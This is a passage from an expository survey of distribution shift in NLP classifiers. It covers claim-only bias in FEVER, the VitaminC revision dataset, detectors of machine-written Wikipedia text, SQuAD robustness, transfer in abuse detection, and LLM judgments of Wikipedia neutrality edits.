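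Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone, and it reached 61.7% accuracy on FEVER's development set, where the three labels are equally common and guessing gives 33.3%. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a later model, scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence. Without the "not enough information" cases, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%, so the evidence added only 13 points.

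Some of this accuracy could come from knowledge rather than phrasing, because BERT had learned from Wikipedia before it was trained on FEVER. To estimate how much, Schuster and colleagues trained an older network on the claims alone. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, so most of its advantage over guessing did not depend on outside knowledge, although BERT may have known more than this network did.

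Large language models have more memorized information to draw on when judging a claim. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge claims and cite the sentences they relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that used only the evidence should switch to "not enough information", but on FEVER the models often kept their verdict. Some of those verdicts may still have been justified, because other sentences in a document can support the same claim.

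Another trace is the word overlap between claim and evidence, which a claim-only test cannot detect. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the overlap in FEVER is 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted ones and 54% for the rest. A classifier could therefore gain accuracy by answering "supported" whenever the overlap is high.

Schuster and colleagues also built a test in which a claim's wording does not help predict its label. For each of 239 claims with evidence, they wrote by hand a second claim and a second piece of evidence stating a contrary fact. Combining the old and new sentences gives four claim-evidence pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once. Three models trained on FEVER scored 81% to 86% on ordinary supported and refuted claims but 56% to 59% on the new pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers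 then gave more weight in training to claims that contain a give-away phrase but have an unexpected label. This raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs by 3.3 points and lowered it on the ordinary ones by 1.6, as expected if the model had been relying on such phrases.

### Near-identical evidence from Wikipedia's revisions

The hand-written pairs were too few for training, and some contained invented facts, such as an American Tim Roth. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, found more contrasting sentences in Wikipedia's editing history. Their dataset, VitaminC, starts from about 200 million revisions of popular English articles, pages linked from them, the articles used for FEVER, and articles on COVID-19. A classifier selected about 305,000 changed sentences likely to contain a new fact, and annotators confirmed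 107,056 of them.

One editor, for example, changed only the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany, from 349 to 444. The claim that there were more than 400 cases is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one. Where possible, annotators wrote two claims for each revision, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. Each claim appears with both verdicts, so a classifier cannot tell which is right from the claim's wording alone. Annotators were also told not to copy exact phrases or values, which makes shared words a weaker clue.

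Most real revisions concern facts that change often, such as quantities. To cover other facts, annotators rewrote evidence sentences from FEVER to mean the opposite. These synthetic revisions account for 163,180 of the 488,904 claim-evidence pairs (33%).

The table gives the percentage accuracy of two sizes of ALBERT, a language model related to BERT. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims on which the model's verdict changed when the researchers replaced the evidence with a contrasting sentence.

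| Model | Training set | FEVER test | Real revisions | Synthetic revisions | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | FEVER | 95.1 | 54.8 | 79.2 | 55.5 |
| Small | VitaminC | 74.6 | 86.2 | 89.8 | 84.1 |
| Small | Both | 94.2 | 86.3 | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| Large | FEVER | 96.5 | 58.6 | 84.2 | 64.6 |
| Large | VitaminC | 76.0 | 88.6 | 93.8 | 89.6 |
| Large | Both | 96.1 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 90.9 |

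In the test set of real revisions, 50.2% of the pairs are labeled "supported". Always giving that answer would therefore score within 5 points of the small model trained on FEVER and within 9 points of the large one. Accuracy fell from over 95% almost to this baseline.

This is partly due to the third label. The FEVER examples in this experiment pair a "not enough information" claim with a neutral sentence from a related article, whereas VitaminC often pairs it with a sentence that differs from the supporting one by a single missing fact. A classifier that has learned to recognise unrelated sentences will miss such cases. But they make up only 21% of the real revisions, so a model that got them all wrong and everything else right would still score 79%.

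Training on revisions alone raises accuracy on real revisions by about 30 points but lowers it on the FEVER test by about 20. Training on both sets keeps the gain and lowers FEVER accuracy by less than one point. For the large model trained on FEVER, the source drop (its score on FEVER minus its score on revisions) is 38 points, and the target drop (how far it falls short of a model trained on VitaminC when both are tested on revisions) is 30. Most of the loss therefore comes from the training set rather than the difficulty of the revisions. VitaminC has about two and a half times as many training examples as FEVER, which could account for some of its advantage, but quantity is not the only reason. When the researchers fixed the training set at 100,000 examples, models trained with a larger share of VitaminC did better on two sets of deliberately difficult claims.

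Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, repeated the comparison with RoBERTa and found similar losses in both directions. On VitaminC, a model trained on FEVER scored an average F1 of 0.62 over the three labels, compared with 0.87 for a model trained on VitaminC. On FEVER, a model trained on VitaminC scored 0.65, compared with 0.89 for one trained on FEVER.

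### Revisions as evidence, annotators as authors

The editing history supplied the evidence sentence in each VitaminC example, and annotators wrote the claim. The 70 people who wrote and reviewed the claims were native English speakers whom the researchers hired through TransPerfect, a translation company, so they were as far removed from Wikipedia's community as crowdworkers are. A pair is labeled "refuted" because an annotator wrote the claim to contradict that version of the evidence sentence, whether or not editors thought the version was wrong. The 55% to 59% scores on real revisions therefore measure how well classifiers handle real changes in the evidence, which is mainly input shift. They don't measure how often classifiers would agree with editors about which facts need correcting.

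Training on purpose-written claims is also not always a handicap. Pan and colleagues tested models on natural claims, which people had made of their own accord, about subjects such as climate change and medicine. Models trained on purpose-written claims lost 37% of the F1 that a model trained on the target data would reach, while models trained on other natural claims lost 56%. The researchers suspected that the large size of FEVER and VitaminC explained the difference, so they cut every training set to 800 examples, and the advantage disappeared. But 800 examples were too few for a fair comparison. A model trained on 800 FEVER examples had an averaged F1 of 0.222 on VitaminC, the same score as a program that calls every claim supported. The experiment shows that size matters, but not whether a large set of natural claims would beat a large set of purpose-written ones.

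VitaminC contains a cleaner comparison of artificial and real text changes. Schuster and colleagues first trained a classifier to distinguish factual changes from changes in wording using PAWS, a set of Wikipedia sentences that researchers had altered by swapping words and by translating them into another language and back. It reached an F1 of 0.93 on PAWS test data. On real revisions, its area under the ROC curve was 0.72, about the same as the 0.71 from counting how many characters the editor had changed. The same model trained on annotated revisions reached 0.92. Schuster and colleagues think this is because the changes in PAWS mix up the names in a sentence, which editors rarely do when they update a fact.

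### Later models on VitaminC

Newer language models reach the level of the 2021 classifiers without any training on VitaminC. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, tested two small models with 8 billion parameters each. On VitaminC, Qwen3 scored 88.8% and a version of Llama 3.1 scored 87.8%. On FEVER, Qwen3 scored 61.5% and the Llama model scored 74.5%. FEVER is harder in other ways, since 17% of its claims need evidence from more than one sentence and its "not enough information" claims come with no evidence, so the lower scores do not mean that revisions have become easier to classify than purpose-made text.

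Dixit and Pandey's full system, which also searches for evidence, generates several answers and picks the best, scored 99.8% on VitaminC. However, they trained its language model on all splits of the dataset, possibly including the test split, so its 84.7% on FEVER is more trustworthy.

Changed numbers, which are common in VitaminC, still cause errors elsewhere. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) altered the numbers in true claims to make them false. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro classified 74.0% of the altered claims as false. It caught 86% to 93% for four of the six kinds of alteration. Its lowest rate, 17%, was for claims whose number had been replaced with a row of "#" signs. Labelling these claims false is debatable, because they could also count as unverifiable.

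The same study gives a clear example of a model learning how its training examples were made. After training on original claims and on claims with numbers blanked out with "#" signs, an 8-billion-parameter model recognised every blanked-out claim in the test as false, but it was right only 18% to 39% of the time on the five other kinds of alteration. It had apparently learned that "#" signs mean "false" and little about comparing a number with the evidence. Training on all six kinds raised the average to 97.7%, but all six were made by the same procedure as the test. When Aarnes and Setty left one kind out of training at a time, accuracy on the missing kind stayed above 93% for approximate values, ranges and random numbers, but fell to 67% for negated numbers, 62% for numbers written as words and 13% for blanked-out numbers.

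### Machine-written text for Wikipedia's editing tasks

Language models also leave traces in the text they produce. Most datasets for training detectors of machine-written text use a generic prompt, such as one asking for a Wikipedia article on a given subject. Editors who use language models tend to ask for more specific help, and the result follows the surrounding text more closely. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from these more specific requests, which ask a model to write the first paragraph of a new section, continue a paragraph, summarise an article for its opening section, or rewrite a biased passage neutrally.

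The researchers took 25,485 human-written texts from the English, Portuguese and Vietnamese Wikipedias and had six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, each write a counterpart to every text, producing 152,910 machine-written texts. The human texts all date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so there is very little doubt about which texts people wrote. Judges' standards and labelling errors, which complicate every comparison of bias classifiers, therefore hardly matter here. The tests contain equal numbers of human and machine texts, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

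Quaremba and colleagues ran 12 detectors of three types.

| Type of detector | How it decides | Largest reported fall in accuracy, generic to task-specific text |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Computes statistics, such as how predictable the text is to a language model, and compares them with a threshold | 32 points |
| Off-the-shelf | Applies an existing detector without further training | 20 points |
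| Supervised | Fine-tunes a language model on labelled examples of the task | 10 points |

The figure for off-the-shelf detectors looks too low. All four scored above 93% on generic articles but between 47% and 73% on the editing tasks, so each lost at least 20 points, and some did no better than guessing.

Supervised detectors performed best, with average accuracies of 83% to 92% on new paragraphs, continued paragraphs and summaries. Their accuracy was only 64% to 66% on single sentences rewritten for neutrality, because a neutral rewrite keeps most of the original words and so contains little machine writing to detect. Accuracy rose to 80% for whole English paragraphs. The zero-shot detectors averaged at most 65% on any task.

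### Transfer in one direction

Quaremba and colleagues then tested whether a detector trained on one kind of machine text works on another. They fine-tuned mDeBERTa, the best detector in the earlier tests, either on task-specific text (introductory paragraphs and summaries from their own benchmark) or on generic text from Wikipedia, news or customer reviews. In English, the detector trained on task-specific text had an average accuracy of 89.7% across the test sets. Detectors trained on generic text reached at most 73.3% on task-specific text, even when the training and test text both came from Wikipedia. The pattern was the same for most other combinations of language and generator, but strongest in English.

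The 89.7% figure is an average and the 73.3% figure is a maximum, so the two are not quite comparable. The average also seems to include the detector's own kind of test data, on which detectors scored 92.8% to 100%. Without it, the average on the three generic sets would be between 86% and 89%, still well above 73.3%.

To find the cause, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word or symbol contributed to a classifier's output. They compared two versions of the detector, both trained on English Wikipedia text. The one trained on generic articles depended heavily on formatting, such as "==", which marks a heading in Wikipedia's markup, and "#", which marks one in Markdown, a format chatbots often use. The one trained on task-specific text gave more weight to words with a meaning of their own.

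Heading marks could explain the asymmetry. A language model asked for a whole article tends to add headings, so a detector can separate generic articles from human text by looking for heading marks. That rule fails on a single paragraph or a rewritten sentence, which has no headings. A detector trained on such paragraphs has to rely on differences in the writing itself, which are also present in generic articles. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, for example by deleting the heading marks and retraining the detector. The feature analysis also covers only Wikipedia, so it does not explain why detectors trained on generic news or reviews failed too.

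Detectors trained on one realistic task did not work well on others. A detector trained on English summaries averaged 72.1% on the other tasks, and one trained on introductory paragraphs averaged 60.5%. Detectors trained on continued paragraphs or neutral rewrites scored close to chance. Quaremba and colleagues therefore recommend training on a mixture of tasks.

### Imitated edits

None of the machine text in the benchmark comes from an editing history. The researchers chose the tasks from surveys of how editors say they use language models, but left out some common uses, such as translation. They also had to guess at the prompts. For new and continued paragraphs, GPT-4o read the human-written paragraph and listed questions about its content, which the language models then answered with the help of web pages. An editor writing a new paragraph has no finished version to take questions from,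 so the imitations may resemble human text more closely than real machine-assisted edits do. That would make the benchmark harder than actual use.

Other features may make the benchmark easier than real edits. Editors can correct a model's draft before saving it, or keep only a sentence or two, whereas the benchmark mostly uses unedited output. Its continued paragraphs do mix human and machine writing, and most zero-shot detectors were close to guessing on them. The human texts are all from 2022 or earlier, so none are by people who have picked up habits from chatbots.

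Real editing histories would solve these problems, but they rarely record whether an editor used a language model. Researchers therefore cannot currently get both real edits and labels known to be correct on a large scale.

The even split between human and machine text also makes the detectors look better than they would in practice. Quaremba and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of new Wikipedia articles may be machine-generated. At that base rate, a detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of text would raise about two false alarms for every machine-written article it found.

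## Whether stability on one new dataset predicts stability on the next

Quaremba and colleagues found that a detector trained on one editing task often failed on another, so a developer whose classifier has kept its score on one new dataset needs to know how likely it is to do so on the next. Researchers have studied this by testing many models on many datasets, mostly for question answering, language inference and abusive language. Models that scored higher on their source data usually did better on new text too, but how much a model's score fell on one new dataset was a poor guide to how much it fell on another.

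### A new sample and a new domain

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, consists of Wikipedia passages and questions that crowdworkers wrote about them. A model must pick out the words in the passage that answer each question. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how much its words overlap with a human answer.

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD. They kept the original interface, instructions and pay, and changed only the source of the passages. They tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 others.

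| Source of the new passages | Models' average loss in F1 | Humans' loss in F1 | Points gained on the new set per point gained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The new Wikipedia passages are a new sample from the same list of articles. The small loss on them suggests that years of competition had not tuned the models to the particular questions in the old test. Newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews are new domains. The models that lost little on the new sample lost 14 points on Reddit and 17 on Amazon, although people found those passages only slightly harder. Hube and Fetahu's 100 sentences from the Abortion article lie somewhere between the two cases, since they came from Wikipedia but from a single disputed page.

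Miller and colleagues looked for a measurable cause of the losses. They sorted the questions by type of answer, by how much the grammar of the question differed from that of the passage, and by the reasoning required. They then reweighted the models' original scores to match the mix in each new set. The change in mix explained only a small part of the loss, so a developer who had checked these properties in advance would not have foreseen most of it.

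### Scores on a line

When each model's score on a new set is plotted against its SQuAD score, the points lie close to a straight line. The line accounts for 97% of the variation in scores on the newspaper passages and 89% on the Amazon reviews. The last column of the table gives the slope for each set. On Amazon the slope is well above 1, so models with higher SQuAD scores lost fewer points. XLNet-123, with 94.9 on SQuAD, lost 9.2 points, and the older AllenNLP BiDAF, with 77.2, lost 21.0.

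Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found such lines for many image classifiers and offered an explanation that does not depend on images. They first convert each accuracy to a probit, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. An accuracy of 0.50 becomes 0 and one of 0.84 becomes about 1. Suppose the two classes form two round clouds of points, and that in the target the centres of the clouds are α times as far apart and the clouds γ times as wide. For a linear classifier with many features,

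probit(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(source accuracy).

With α/γ = 0.7, classifiers with source accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 fall to 0.82 and 0.72, so they lose about the same amount and keep their order. The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to anything the classifiers learned. A change of judges could violate that assumption, because a classifier trained on crowdsourced labels may have learned the original judges' habits.

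The fitted line gives a more precise prediction than Ben-David's bound, which only puts an upper limit on the loss. But fitting it requires testing several models on labelled target data.

### Effective robustness

A high target score may only mean that a model is good in general. Effective robustness is meant to separate general quality from resistance to the shift. It is a model's target score minus the score the line predicts from its source score. If the line predicts a target score of 70 for a model that scores 90 on the source, and the model scores 75, its effective robustness is 5.

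In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared more than 350 models' scores on SQuAD with their scores on 15 other datasets. For nearly all the models fine-tuned on SQuAD, the SQuAD score predicted the scores on the other datasets. Architecture, number of parameters and two training methods designed to improve robustness made little difference to this relationship. Models that were only prompted, with or without a few examples, scored much higher on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score.

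The best model with examples in its prompt scored about the same as the best fine-tuned model on the 15 targets but more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. Its effective robustness came from a lower source score rather than a higher target score. The always-positive baseline can look robust in the same way. Its F1 is the same on every balanced set, so it lies above any line on which real classifiers lose points.

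The line for the average of 15 datasets also hides differences between them. On the new Wikipedia sample, all models scored about the same as on SQuAD. DROP also takes its passages from Wikipedia, but its questions require reasoning with numbers and other discrete steps. Fine-tuned models improved quickly on DROP only once they had passed about 70 on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, gains on SQuAD came with smaller gains than on other datasets, and most prompted models lost their advantage.

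Classification shows a similar tendency. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes BOSS, a benchmark with five language tasks, including toxicity detection, and three shifted datasets for each. Another survey, *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), reports that source and target performance rose together on BOSS, and that performance dropped significantly on the shifted texts of GLUE-X, which covers eight tasks. These findings are compatible, since a model can do better than others on new text and still do badly on it.

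### When the line breaks or slopes down

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes cases in which classifiers that score better on the source score worse on the target. This happens when a feature predicts the label in the source but is misleading in the target. Sentence length may have been such a feature in the citation data. If so, among classifiers that differ mainly in the weight they give to length, the best on Featured Articles would be the worst on ordinary ones. Teney and colleagues proved for a simple linear model that adding such a feature reduces source error and increases target error if the shift is large enough.

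They found the pattern in real text too. On WildTime-arXiv, a set of research papers whose source and target data come from different periods, training runs tended to reach their best source accuracy and their best target accuracy at different stages. Keeping the version with the best source accuracy would therefore have meant discarding one that did better on the target. They also found that target accuracy tended to fall as source accuracy rose in another team's published results on three language-inference benchmarks. In the same team's question-answering results, where the shifts were milder, the two tended to rise together.

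Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed cases in which target scores fall as source scores rise, because of the models they compared. Researchers usually train every model for a long time and keep the versions with the highest source scores, which leaves out versions that do slightly worse on the source and better on the target. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not establish how common these cases are.

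Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can also make the relation between source and target accuracy negative. They proved a lower limit on the target error of linear classifiers under these conditions and demonstrated the effect on synthetic and real data. Neutrality labels are noisy whether they come from crowdworkers or from edits, so a developer cannot assume that the crowd-trained classifier with the best test score will also be the best on Wikipedia.

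### Equal scores, different classifiers

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that are equally good on the source but behave differently elsewhere. Some retrained copies of a classifier then fail and others do not, depending on arbitrary choices such as the random numbers at the start of training. They distinguish this from a conflict between source and target, such as a misleading feature that every good source classifier must use, which would make all the copies fail in the same way.

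In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a language inference dataset, changing only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's own test data, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93% of the questions on average.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set for detecting models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it contains the same words, which is wrong for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the 100 copies scored from 0% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. The copies agreed on most other kinds of sentence in HANS, so a test without this kind would not have shown the difference.

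The training run does not always matter this much. Awadalla and colleagues trained RoBERTa with different random choices and found little difference in its average robustness on question answering. But a successful transfer test covers only the trained copy that was tested, so a developer who retrains the classifier on the same data would have to test it again.

### Abusive language, where the class itself changes

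The new SQuAD test sets kept the task and the annotation procedure fixed, whereas datasets of abusive language often differ in what counts as abuse as well as in their text. Researchers usually score classifiers on these datasets by macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) reports that this score most commonly falls by 20 to 40 points when a classifier moves to a different dataset. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) cites a study of four datasets in which the loss ranged from 2 to 30 points, so a classifier tested only where the loss was 2 points would have seemed stable.

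Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) tried to separate the causes in their paper *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*. They trained BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated by ten crowdworkers for whether it was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. They then tested the classifier on tweets from two other datasets with more specific labels.

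| Tweets labelled | Number | Share classified correctly | Share after removing Wikipedia-specific normal comments from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 27,150 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Racist | 1,976 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Normal | 53,851 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The classifier's macro-averaged F1 was 0.89 on both the tweets and Wikipedia's own test comments, but this match depends on the mix of tweets. Abusive tweets, whose definition is closest to "toxic", make up 72% of the positive cases. The classifier found 29% of the sexist and racist tweets.

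To estimate the effect of topic, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko grouped the training comments by words that tend to occur together. They found that 54% concerned Wikipedia's own business, such as sources, deletions and page layout, and that few of those were toxic. When they removed the normal ones from training, the classifier gained 2 to 5 points on each kind of abuse and one point on normal tweets, and lost nothing on Wikipedia.

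Changing the ratio of toxic to normal comments from 1:10 to 1:1 left the macro-averaged F1 almost the same (0.899 and 0.896), but the classifier found more of the abuse and wrongly flagged more normal tweets. Tripling the size of a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments made no difference.

Most of the gap between abusive and sexist tweets therefore remained after these changes. The researchers attribute it to the definitions, because a tweet that defends sexism counts as sexist in the Twitter data even if it is polite. But they did not relabel the tweets by Wikipedia's definition, so they did not measure how much of the loss came from annotation. The Wikipedia data also contain few examples of sexism or racism, which would produce the same low scores as a different definition.

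*Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) argues that shared definitions and sampling methods matter more than class sizes. In its tests, training on a very small dataset of mostly explicit COVID-related abuse produced a better detector of implicit COVID-related abuse than training on any of the general datasets. *Hidden behind the obvious* reports that studies disagree on whether a larger share of abusive examples helps transfer, hurts it or has no clear effect.

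A more recent paper, *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026), separates the effect of language from the effect of the dataset. It takes a detector trained on English tweets and tests it on a second dataset in English, French and Arabic. The performance loss on the English part is due to the dataset, and any additional loss on the French and Arabic parts is due to the language. The dataset effect still combines differences in topic, sampling and annotation.

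### Larger pretrained models

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied this question directly. They trained language models of several sizes on up to 128 examples from one of two language-inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and tested them on seven others. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model from each of two families after training on 128 SNLI examples. Guessing gives 50%.

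| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT lost 10 points on MNLI and did no better than guessing on PAWS. It beat OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trailed it by 20 on PAWS, so a developer who chose between them using only one of those two datasets could pick the worse model for the other dataset.

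Two target scores can rise together simply because both follow the source score. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues recorded the scores at many points during training, predicted each target score from the source score, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. A difference of +3 means the model scored 3 points higher on that test than predicted. They then checked whether a model that beat its prediction on one test also beat it on another at the same point in training.

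Once a model's source score was known, a good result on one new dataset did not reliably predict a good result on the next. The relation between the same two tests could be positive for one model and negative for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made it consistent. The study covers only language inference and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test sets before. It also follows individual models through training, which is narrower than comparing many finished ones.

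*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that larger models did better when detectors of veiled hate speech were moved between datasets. This is compatible with Awadalla and colleagues' finding that size does not improve effective robustness, since a larger model may score higher on both source and target without doing better on the target than its source score would predict. Jasper and Stella did best on their own test data, but NV-Embed did best across datasets.

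Training on more varied data can also help. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a language model on a collection of hate-speech datasets, leaving out one at a time, and the model generally did better on the missing dataset than it had without any such training. Varied data did not close the gap in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, which trained detectors of machine-written text on nine of the ten domains in the MAGE benchmark and tested them on the tenth. The detectors fell well short of their source scores every time, and the losses were larger on separately built benchmarks, so results on a held-out part of one dataset overestimated performance on the next. Pooling several benchmarks for training raised the scores on a new one but left them far below the source scores.

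A developer who only needs to choose a model may not need stable scores if the ranking of models carries over to new datasets. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 models by how well they assign subjects to texts. The rankings on two collections of natural text had a correlation of 0.958, and the ranking on a synthetic collection was similar to both, but less so than they were to each other. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), by contrast, models typically moved six or seven places between tests of common sense and the practical tasks they are supposed to predict, and the top three seldom matched.

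One likely reason for the difference is that the SHELF comparison kept the task the same, while the other comparison changed it. Moving from crowdsourced labels to edit labels also partly changes the task, and the ranking of Asthana and colleagues' two classifiers reversed between CW-hard and the edit labels.

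## Language models given instructions instead of training labels

A large language model can classify text without a labelled training set. The developer describes the classes in a prompt, the written input to the model, and the model outputs a label. The prompt can quote the community's own rule. Transfer can still be a problem, because the model's general training also affects how it applies the rule, and a written rule can leave out conventions that the people who apply it follow.

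### Quoting the neutrality policy

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this on the sentence pairs from *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, each of which contains a sentence before and after a neutrality edit. They counted the old version as biased and the editor's rewrite as neutral, and drew a balanced sample of 300.

ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4 classified the sentences. One prompt gave no definition of neutrality, a second quoted principles from the NPOV policy, and a third listed only rules about wording, the part of the policy that these edits concern. Each prompt included either no examples or ten labelled edits on the same topic, which makes 18 combinations of model, definition and examples. The table shows the accuracy of each, where guessing gives 0.50.

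| Model | No definition | No definition, ten examples | Policy | Policy, ten examples | Wording rules | Wording rules, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Medium | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The average is 0.58, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.03. Accuracy did not differ significantly between prompts for any of the models, so quoting the policy made no measurable difference. More elaborate prompts did not help either. GPT-4 reached 64% when it reasoned step by step and saw 20 worked examples, and 61% with a prompt it had refined itself.

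These figures are not comparable with the balanced accuracy of 0.83 that Asthana and colleagues' edit-trained classifier reached on edit labels. The neutral sentences in that test came from Featured Articles, whereas both classes in this test come from edited passages.

Some of the errors may also be in the labels. An editor who removes one slanted phrase may leave another, and the edited sentence is still labeled neutral. One editor changed a claim that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions to say that it "treats" them, which is stronger. Each label records one editor's decision, and the nine editors in Asthana and colleagues' check hardly agreed on which changes concerned point of view. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not measure how well experienced editors would do on the same sentences, so it is unclear how far 0.58 is below the best score one could realistically expect.

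### Opposite errors from the same instructions

ChatGPT 3.5 called too many sentences biased, Mistral-Medium called too many neutral, and GPT-4 made both kinds of error about equally often. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 flagged 83% of the sentences as biased, although only half were. Together with its average accuracy of 0.54, this implies a recall of about 0.87 and a false-positive rate of about 0.79. Its F1 was about 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 from flagging every sentence.

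With ten examples, ChatGPT 3.5 flagged only 59% of the sentences. Its accuracy rose slightly to 0.56, but its F1 fell to about 0.60. The examples had mainly made the model flag fewer sentences, so a developer who looked only at F1 would wrongly conclude that they had done harm.

Switching models may therefore change the share of flagged sentences even when the prompt and text stay the same, much as hiring annotators with a different standard would.

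Many false alarms came from sentences that only report someone else's loaded words. The models flagged a sentence saying that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and Mistral-Medium flagged one saying that Iran's rulers had denounced neckties as a "decadent symbol of western oppression". Hube and Fetahu had made the same criticism of classifiers that rely on word lists.

### Crowdworkers preferred the models' rewrites

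Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rewrite 200 biased sentences neutrally, and compared the results with the editors' versions. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 did. Ignoring common words such as "the", GPT-4 added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about 4 for the editors. The editors deleted more words than they added, while GPT-4 did the opposite.

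Crowdworkers judged the same kind of output very differently, preferring GPT-4's rewrites to those of human editors. In the study, 147 Americans recruited through Prolific each saw ten biased sentences, each with an editor's rewrite and one by GPT-4. Without knowing which was which, they chose the one that increased neutrality more. They picked GPT-4's version 70% of the time when it had rewritten the sentence directly, and 69% of the time when it had first written a critique of the original. They found GPT-4's version more fluent in 65% and 57% of the comparisons, respectively.

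In a pilot study, workers could answer that the two versions were equally neutral. They did so in 21% of cases, and the preference for GPT-4 remained. All the comparisons in the main experiment used the same 44 sentences, so the published interval of 67% to 73% probably understates the uncertainty. GPT-4 also corrected grammar and style, which may have made its versions seem more neutral than they were.

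A developer who used crowdworkers to evaluate GPT-4 would therefore conclude that it neutralises text better than Wikipedia's editors do, while one who compared its edits with the editors' changes would conclude that it edits carelessly. Neither test shows whether the model's or the editor's version follows the policy better. In some cases, such as the herbal clinic, Ashkinaze and colleagues thought the model had arguably applied the policy more faithfully than the editor.

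They suspect that the preference comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers people in general like. If so, leaving out crowdsourced labels does not remove the influence of outsiders' judgments, because the model has already learned from them.

In *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), Wikipedia editors said that language models often breach the site's neutrality policy because their tone is too positive or promotional, especially when they write from scratch. These editors were describing their general experience with language models, not the 44 rewritten sentences. A direct comparison would need editors and crowdworkers to judge the same pairs.

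### Newer models still disagree about neutrality

The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so 0.58 is not an estimate of a current model's score. More capable models may still apply different standards. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) had four newer models rate articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. The prompt included a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy.

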